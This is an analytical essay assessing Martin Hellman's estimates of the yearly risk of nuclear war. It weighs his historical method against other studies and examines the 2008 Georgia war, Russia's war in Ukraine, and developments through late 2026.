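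All of this assumes that the past is a fair guide to the future, but Kennedy and Khrushchev may have frightened their successors into being careful. Only the earliest of Hellman's three initiating events led to a crisis, which is what we'd expect if leaders had learned. Hellman answers that if they had learned properly, the later two events wouldn't have happened. He treats these considerations as cancelling out and keeps his one-in-three figure, but he gives no particular reason why they should cancel.

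Hellman's example from 2008 can support either side. Russia hinted that it might base bombers in Cuba in response to the American missile defense plan, and the general about to lead the US Air Force said that this would cross "a red line." Hellman thinks this came close to a full-blown crisis. But Russia issued a denial and quietly sent some military aircraft on visits instead, which is roughly how a government that remembered the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would behave.

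Governments also learned from these events. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes the hotline for rapid communication that Washington and Moscow set up after the crisis. In the late 1960s, after a series of accidents, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times.

Hellman doubts that safeguards work as well as the people in charge believe. He cites Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who spoke to Robert McNamara in 2004 about the electronic locks McNamara had ordered for America's Minuteman missiles. Blair said the Strategic Air Command had set the combination to eight zeros, and launch crews had to confirm, as part of their checklist, that nobody had changed it. The locks came into real use only in 1977. Hellman also points to the time Kennedy had to think. George Ball, one of Kennedy's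 advisers, recalled that a group of the advisers later agreed they would almost certainly have made the wrong decision if forced to choose within 48 hours.

Nobody can say how much all of this has changed the odds. If learning has halved the risk, an order-of-magnitude estimate would barely change. Learning would have to cut the risk about tenfold to affect the argument much.

### A changing world

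The end of the Cold War is a harder problem, because most of Hellman's record comes from before it. Barrett and colleagues used his crisis rate in their own model but thought it was probably too high, because they expected fewer crises with Russia than with the Soviet Union. Writing the year before Russia annexed Crimea, they added that relations could get worse again. Hellman replies that his three initiating events began about twenty years apart, in 1959, 1981 and 2002, so they did not end with the Soviet Union. Three dates are weak evidence of a pattern, but they count against the idea that the danger ended in 1991.

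Hellman's assumption of a constant yearly risk makes little difference, because the chance of getting through a lifetime without a war depends almost entirely on the average risk, even if the risk varies from year to year. Uncertainty about the average matters more. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average is 1%, but the chance of a war in 85 years is about 44%, compared with 57% if we knew the risk was 1%. The figure is lower because the risk may be only 0.1% throughout. Hellman's lifetime figures are therefore somewhat too high for anyone who accepts his central estimate but is very unsure of it.

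### Who decides what counts as close?

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war and sorted the routes to war into 14 scenarios, but they declined to calculate a probability. That would have required judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, and they point out that experts disagree completely about this. Some think many incidents came very close, while others think none since the Second World War has. Baum and colleagues concluded that any numbers at this stage would involve "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite mistaken.

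Hellman's answer is that people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to act on some view of it. When he writes down a number and his reasons, a critic can attack the number or bring new evidence. He adds that many disagreements won't affect the conclusion. He considers nuclear deterrence at least 1,000 times riskier than living next to a nuclear plant, so a critic whose estimate is 100 times smaller than his should still want the risk cut by a factor of ten. (At the bottom of his 2008 range, the margin would be only a factor of two.)

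Spencer Graves, who uses a similar method based on the Cuban crisis and a 1983 Soviet false alarm, makes the same point more bluntly. When someone accused him of speculating, he replied that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible. This is a good argument for making estimates, but it gives no reason to think a particular estimate is accurate. Baum and colleagues could accept it and still wait for better evidence.

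### Only survivors keep records

Baum and colleagues raise another difficulty with using the peaceful decades as evidence. If the risk since 1960 had been 10% a year, only about one world in 500 would have gone sixty years without a war. But if a war left nobody to write history, every historian would live in one of those worlds and see the same record of peace that we do.

This objection suggests that the risk may be higher than it looks, which could undermine Hellman's reason for ruling out 10%. He addresses it only indirectly, in a footnote to his 2020 comments, where he says that if McNamara was right that we have been lucky, 10% "might have to be reconsidered." He leaves the question to later studies. The objection is strongest for a war that kills everyone. A smaller nuclear war would leave survivors to record it, so the lack of one is evidence that such wars are not frequent.

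### What other analysts found

Barrett and colleagues got a number close to Hellman's using a very different method. They studied only inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

Their model follows the American warning procedure. If one type of sensor gives a signal, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If another type confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they hold a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences each year, and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. The researchers knew of no American warning that had led to a Missile Attack Conference. The one comparable Russian case was in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket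 looked like a possible missile and Russia's leader considered a nuclear response.

The model gives a median risk of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median drops to 0.3%.

The agreement with Hellman is weaker support than it seems. His 1% is meant to cover every route to war, while their estimate covers only false alarms. They also had almost no evidence about whether a leader would launch. For a step that has never gone wrong, their method first treats every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for the record. After a single alarm that ended without a launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch the next time. They acknowledge that the method is better at producing ranges than best estimates, and their range includes both 0.1% and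 1%.

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) considers together crises, false alarms and conventional wars that turn nuclear, but leaves out surprise attacks in peacetime, deranged leaders and terrorists. It fits Hellman's question better than his own Cuban calculation or a study of false alarms does, because no single route to nuclear war accounts for all of the danger.

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the book that includes Hellman's 2021 chapter, Scouras concludes that no one method is a "silver bullet." He recommends combining probabilistic risk assessment with historical case studies, expert judgment and the theory of complex systems.

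### The study Congress ordered

Hellman has always presented his numbers as a reason for others to study the risk more rigorously. In 2008 he published a petition calling on scientists around the world to carry out full risk analyses of deterrence. He turned to the National Academies in 2011 because they often advise the US government on such matters and were then studying the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Congress eventually ordered a study of nuclear risk in its defense act for 2020.

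In September 2020, Hellman advised the study's committee to begin by estimating the yearly probability of full-scale war, to the nearest power of ten or even more roughly, and to leave smaller nuclear wars and terrorism for later. He reasoned that a terrorist bomb would be unlikely to kill 100,000 people, while a full-scale war would probably kill more than a billion. Terrorism would therefore be the greater risk only if it were at least 10,000 times more likely. He also asked the committee to consider what level of risk would be acceptable, since an estimate is not much use for decisions without one.

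The report, published in 2023, covers methods for analyzing the risk. Its history of the subject supports Hellman's complaint that hardly anyone had tried to measure the overall danger. The National Academies found that for decades American analysts relied mainly on expert judgment, war games and calculations of how many weapons would survive an attack. Engineers used probabilistic risk assessment on the weapons, but few people examined how a weapons accident during a crisis might lead to war.

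The US government set the kind of limit on nuclear weapons accidents that Hellman wanted for war. If the explosive in a warhead goes off at a single point by accident, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

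## What did Hellman see in the Georgia war and in Ukraine?

In June 1999 Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO's peacekeepers, which led to the order that the British general Mike Jackson refused for fear of starting World War III. Wesley Clark, the American who gave it, later explained that he hadn't wanted to face shooting down Russian transport planes if they forced their way through NATO airspace, and that he had expected the Russians to back down. Hellman thinks Clark was probably right about that. But anyone assessing the risk would have to estimate the probability that the Russians would back down, and then work out what would have followed if they hadn't.

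Pristina is Hellman's example of how a small clash could grow into a war that neither government wanted. His handout *Rethinking National Security* gives a stranger example. On 11 September 2001, an American F-16 pilot saw the Pentagon burning and thought the Russians had hit it with a cruise missile fired from the sea. Russia had planned an exercise for that day in which strategic bombers would fly toward the United States, but it heard about the terrorist attacks in time to ground the bombers. Nobody fired at Russians in either case, so both are evidence of how a fight might start but little evidence of how far it would go.

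### A warning about Georgia

Hellman says he was writing about Georgia three months before the war there. In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russia and Georgia were both warning they were close to war. Few people noticed, but Hellman mentioned it in the essay he later revised for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

President Bush was then pressing NATO to admit Georgia and Ukraine. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and supporters of expansion reasoned that Russia would never dare to attack a member. Hellman objected that this reasoning assumes an unprovoked attack, and that Russia might feel provoked when the West saw no provocation.

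Hellman thinks something like this happened in 1914. After a Serbian nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria demanded to enter Serbia to deal with terrorist groups. Hellman doesn't consider the demand unreasonable, since the captured assassins had implicated the Serbian military. Serbia rejected it, Austria went to war, and alliance promises much like Article 5 brought in the rest of Europe. Hellman wanted people to know what they would be promising if they let Georgia into NATO, though he wasn't arguing against letting it in.

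The revised essay also names Estonia, Chechnya, Venezuela and Taiwan as possible trouble spots, so it is better read as a warning than a prediction.

### Russian bombers in Cuba

In July 2008, a month before the war, the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that nuclear-capable bombers might go to Cuba if the United States built its missile defense system in Eastern Europe. Hellman calls this the "Cuban Bomber Mini-Crisis". He counts six mistakes behind the 1962 crisis and thinks the United States made five and a half of them again. His 2008 essay compares the two sequences of events, treating the Berlin crisis and the Bay of Pigs as separate steps.

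| Steps to the 1962 crisis | What Hellman saw in 2008 |
|---|---|
| The United States quarrels with Castro's Cuba | Russia quarrels with former Soviet client states |
| The Soviet Union wants recognition as a military equal | The United States regards itself as the only superpower |
| The Berlin crisis and the Bay of Pigs | Disputes over Georgia, Estonia, Chechnya and Venezuela |
| American missiles in Turkey | The planned missile defense system |
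| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Talk of Russian bombers in Cuba |

Observers at the time were calmer. Izvestia's source was an unnamed air force official, though the Kremlin often used the paper for strategic leaks. Arms Control Wonk's *Russia's Mojito Squadron* (2008) said flatly that Russia wasn't going to send such bombers. According to Space War's *US general warns Russia on nuclear bombers in Cuba*, it was unclear whether the plan meant a permanent base or just a refueling stop. General Norton Schwartz made his "red line" remark at his confirmation hearing, when asked what he would recommend if the bombers came. His first advice was to talk the Russians out of it. A Pentagon spokesman called the scenario "hypothetical and speculative", and the Russian Foreign Ministry later dismissed the reports as false.

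Hellman's count treats the steps as equal, which makes 2008 look closer to 1962 than it was. Khrushchev shipped missiles to Cuba, whereas in 2008 a newspaper printed a threat that the Russian government never officially made. The comparison works better as an account of how resentment builds. Putin used it that way in October 2007, when he likened the missile defense plan to the Soviet rockets in Cuba.

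### Who started the war?

In April 2008, France and Germany opposed Bush's plan to put Georgia and Ukraine on the path to NATO membership. The alliance compromised by promising that both would join eventually, without setting a date. Hellman thinks the promise alarmed Russia and emboldened Georgia, which probably expected American support. Bush had also told the Georgians that "the American people will stand with you."

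On 7 August Georgian forces attacked South Ossetia, a breakaway province where Russia had peacekeepers, and shelled its capital, Tskhinvali. Russia then invaded Georgia. Heidi Tagliavini, the Swiss diplomat who led the European Union's inquiry, concluded that the Georgian shelling was the immediate cause of the war and that a "disproportionate response of Russia" followed. The inquiry also found that Georgia had no legal justification for its initial use of force against the peacekeepers.

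In *Critical Thinking and the 2008 Georgian War*, a handout for his 2012 course, Hellman warns that the evidence he selected may make Georgia look more guilty than it was. Russia had been giving passports to South Ossetians, which made Georgia fear that it would soon lose the province for good. A conversation with Putin in February 2008 had also led Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, to believe that Russia was preparing for war.

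Hellman worried most that Americans heard little of this. A Newsweek article compared the invasion to Hitler's takeover of Czechoslovakia and suggested sending the 82nd Airborne Division. In his 2022 report, Hellman says that Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president, wanted the country to be ready for war with Russia if the conflict flared up again. Her position is milder in the transcript in his own handout. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would have to go to war if Georgia were in NATO and Russia invaded, Palin answered, "Perhaps so", saying that the treaty requires it.

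### Did promises and blame trap anyone?

Hellman uses these cases to explain how crises escalate. An ally that expects help takes more risks, and the promise of help then draws its protector into the conflict. Each public believes that the other side is entirely to blame, so a leader who backs down appears to be giving in to an aggressor.

In February 1990 Secretary of State James Baker asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would accept a united Germany in NATO if the alliance's jurisdiction did not move "one inch eastward". Many Russians took this as a promise that NATO would never expand. Baker says he was talking about East Germany, and Gorbachev got nothing in writing. Who is right hardly matters for Hellman's purposes, because a government that feels cheated is dangerous even if it is mistaken.

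The August 2008 war tested the mechanism. American leaders were able to back away, so one-sided blame and a presidential promise weren't enough to force Bush to fight Russia. Ronald Asmus, a former State Department official whose history of the war Hellman cites, reported that Bush's advisers discussed bombing the tunnel through which Russian troops were entering South Ossetia. They rejected the idea because it could have led to fighting with Russia. *War in Georgia and Repercussions for Nuclear Disarmament Cooperation with Russia*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists punishments that people were openly discussing, including canceling a NATO–Russia summit, expelling Russia from the G8 and taking away the 2014 Winter Olympics.

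Georgia was not in NATO, so the alliance had no treaty obligation to defend it. Such an obligation might have made the war more dangerous, but Russia might not have invaded a NATO member at all. In November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian jet near the Syrian border, and Syrian rebels killed the pilot. Russia did not retaliate militarily. Hellman calls this fortunate, while a defender of the alliance would say that Article 5 deterred Russia. Alliances may well make clashes rarer but more dangerous when they happen. Hellman's cases illustrate the second effect but can't show which is larger.

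### Ukraine in 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, Hellman complained that the press almost never mentioned the nuclear risk (*Thinking More Clearly About Nuclear Weapons*, 2014). He didn't think a repeat of the Cuban Missile Crisis was likely, but the Georgia war had happened only six years before, so such confrontations seemed to come about once a decade. He argued that a danger that recurs every decade is ten times as likely to cause a disaster as one that recurs every century.

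If each confrontation has a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, one per decade gives a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 8% over an 85-year life, while one per century gives less than 1% over that life. The reasoning is sound, though two confrontations are weak evidence of how often they happen. Confrontations once a decade would each need a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war to produce Hellman's peacetime figure of 1% a year by themselves. Ten percent is his lowest estimate for the Cuban missile crisis, and it seems far too high for Georgia.

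The column's factual claims have held up less well. President Obama had said in September that Russian combat forces were in Ukraine and that this was "not subject to dispute." Hellman challenged this, citing former CIA analysts who thought the intelligence about a major invasion looked unreliable, though he added that they weren't saying the accusation was wrong. The accusation was right, and in January 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian military personnel had been active in eastern Ukraine from April 2014 and that Russia had deployed troops there on a large scale by August 2014 at the latest.

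Hellman also raised doubts about who had shot dozens of protesters on 20 February 2014 around the Maidan, Kyiv's central square. In a leaked telephone call, Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Paet, described a growing belief that the snipers had worked for someone in the new governing coalition, not for President Yanukovych. Hellman wrote that a German television team had reached the same conclusion, but the words he quotes from them only express doubt about the official conclusion. He didn't endorse the allegation, but said it was "dangerously sloppy thinking" not to take it more seriously. In October 2023 a Kyiv court convicted former officers of the Berkut, Yanukovych's riot police, over killings that day, though it did not hold them responsible for every death.

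These mistakes weaken Hellman's case that Western accounts of the war were badly wrong. They weaken his claim about escalation much less, because people who blame the other side entirely will find it hard to compromise even when they are mostly right. His warning about Ukraine and NATO also looks better now than when he made it. He thought it "extremely dangerous – especially for Ukraine" for NATO's secretary-general to encourage Ukraine's hopes of joining, since Russia would probably respond aggressively.

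### One percent a month

Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. That October, eight days after President Biden warned of the prospect of "Armageddon", Hellman published his report on the Cuban missile crisis, which he updated in November. In it he put the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% for every month the fighting lasted.

Hellman reached the number by judging that the war had raised his peacetime figure at least tenfold, to 10% a year. He restated it as 1% a month, which is nearly the same, to stress the need to end the war quickly. In his terms, the world was now pulling the trigger in nuclear roulette about once a year. That rounds the frequency up considerably, because at 1% a month the accumulated risk takes about 18 months to reach one in six, the risk of a single trigger pull.

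Hellman gives four grounds for the tenfold increase:

- American intelligence had helped Ukraine sink the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and kill roughly a dozen Russian generals. He asks how the United States would react if Russia did the same to it.
- William Perry, the former defense secretary, thought the risk that someone would use a single nuclear weapon was even higher than in 1962.
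- The United States would probably respond with force if Russia used one.
- Most people in the West had an oversimplified view of the war.

Hellman found further support in a warning by Ukraine's top commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, that Russia might use tactical nuclear weapons and that a "limited" nuclear conflict involving the leading powers was possible.

Hellman feared an escalation that would begin with Russia using one nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The political scientist Scott Sagan had said that he would then want the United States to hit back with conventional weapons, against Russia's troops in Ukraine, its Black Sea ships or possibly military sites on Russian soil. General David Petraeus had recommended something similar. Hellman thinks Putin would almost surely have struck back, and nobody can say where the exchange would have stopped.

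All of this is good reason to think the risk had risen, but none of it is enough to support a tenfold increase. The third ground concerns what would follow a nuclear attack, not how likely one was. Perry was talking about a single weapon. The help with the Moskva is ambiguous evidence too, since Russia tolerated it without attacking a NATO country.

Hellman bases his fourth ground on a June 2022 poll in which 85% of Ukrainians said Russia bore at least some responsibility for the war, 70% said the same of their own government and 58% said it of the United States. He checked with one of the lead researchers, who told him the main bias made the sample more pro-Ukrainian. But "some responsibility" is broad enough that the 58% could include Ukrainians who blamed the United States for not sending more weapons sooner.

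He also complains that Washington never settled on a goal. Biden said that Putin "cannot remain in power", Nancy Pelosi promised support until victory, and the defense secretary wanted a weakened Russia. This point is stronger than the one about the poll, because an opponent who thinks he is fighting for his own survival has less reason to stop.

### Fifty-seven months later

The war in Ukraine was still going on in early December 2026. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported daily attacks on Kyiv over the previous week. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November had ended without a breakthrough, and the next round had no date.

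If the risk was 1% a month throughout the 57 months of war so far, the chance of getting this far without a nuclear war was 0.99^57, or about 56%. Getting this far without one is therefore weak evidence against Hellman's number. Someone who, when the war began, gave even odds to 1% a month and to the peacetime 1% a year should now give the lower figure a probability of about 63%.

Hellman also wrote that a risk of 10% a month "might be argued". At that rate the chance of surviving 57 months is about 0.25%, so 10% is almost certainly wrong as an average for the whole war. But he was writing in an unusually tense October, and the record can't rule out a short period that dangerous, because three months at 10% would still leave a 73% chance of survival.

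The fact that nobody has used even one nuclear weapon in the war is a sharper test of Hellman's estimate. In his 2008 calculation, he gave a first use a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. If Russian first use was the main route, then a 1% monthly chance of full-scale war implies a 2% to 10% monthly chance that Russia would use a weapon. The chance of seeing no use in 57 months is about 32% at the 2% rate and again about 0.25% at the 10% rate. His estimate is consistent with this record only if one Russian weapon would have been very likely to lead to full-scale war, or if much of the danger came from elsewhere, such as a false alarm.

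American officials were at least as worried as Hellman in autumn 2022. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that US agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive stopped well short of Crimea, so their estimate was never tested. If it had one chance in ten of threatening Crimea, multiplying that by the agencies' 50% and by Hellman's range for escalation gives a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of full-scale war from that campaign alone. One percent a month was therefore a reasonable guess for that autumn, but it is much harder to defend as an average for nearly five years.

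New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated it for the United States, told the Carnegie Corporation of New York that this was the two countries' first such gap in major constraints in about 50 years. President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the limits while Washington and Moscow worked on a new agreement.

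On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls this useful but "woefully insufficient." He points out that the same countries have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that they are not negotiating arms limits. We can't recalculate the monthly risk from any of this. Hellman doubts that smaller arsenals alone make the world safe, and he expects real disarmament only after relations improve.

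### Do warnings reward threats?

Many people in Eastern Europe drew the opposite lesson from Georgia. In a 2009 open letter to the Obama administration, which Hellman quotes in his handout, former leaders from the region said their countries were "deeply disturbed" to see NATO stand by. They wanted firmer commitments, with defense plans and equipment already in place. They thought the West's mistake was weakness, and the invasion of 2022 seems to support that view.

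The same reasoning applies to talk of nuclear danger. Hellman writes that Russia made nuclear threats over Ukraine to keep the United States from getting more involved. If warnings like his make Western governments hold back, the threats have worked, and Russia and others will have a reason to make more threats. A critic can also argue that dwelling on NATO's promises and Ukraine's faults shifts some of the blame for the invasion away from Putin, who chose to invade.

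Hellman looks for the mistakes his own country can correct. In his report, he calls the invasion unjustified and Putin's most dangerous recent mistake, and he supports Ukraine's resistance. The West can't directly undo Putin's decision, but it can examine its own. He says the war has to end in a way that doesn't reward aggression, and admits that he has no complete solution. He also argues that rethinking national security doesn't reduce military strength, because it doesn't change any deployments.

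This is a fair reply to the charge of taking Russia's side, but it doesn't deal with the incentives. Some of what Hellman recommends would require concessions, such as no longer encouraging Ukraine to hope for NATO membership. By his own 2014 argument, the long-run risk depends on how often confrontations happen as well as on how dangerous each one is, so a concession that calms one crisis could still raise the total risk if it makes the next one come sooner.
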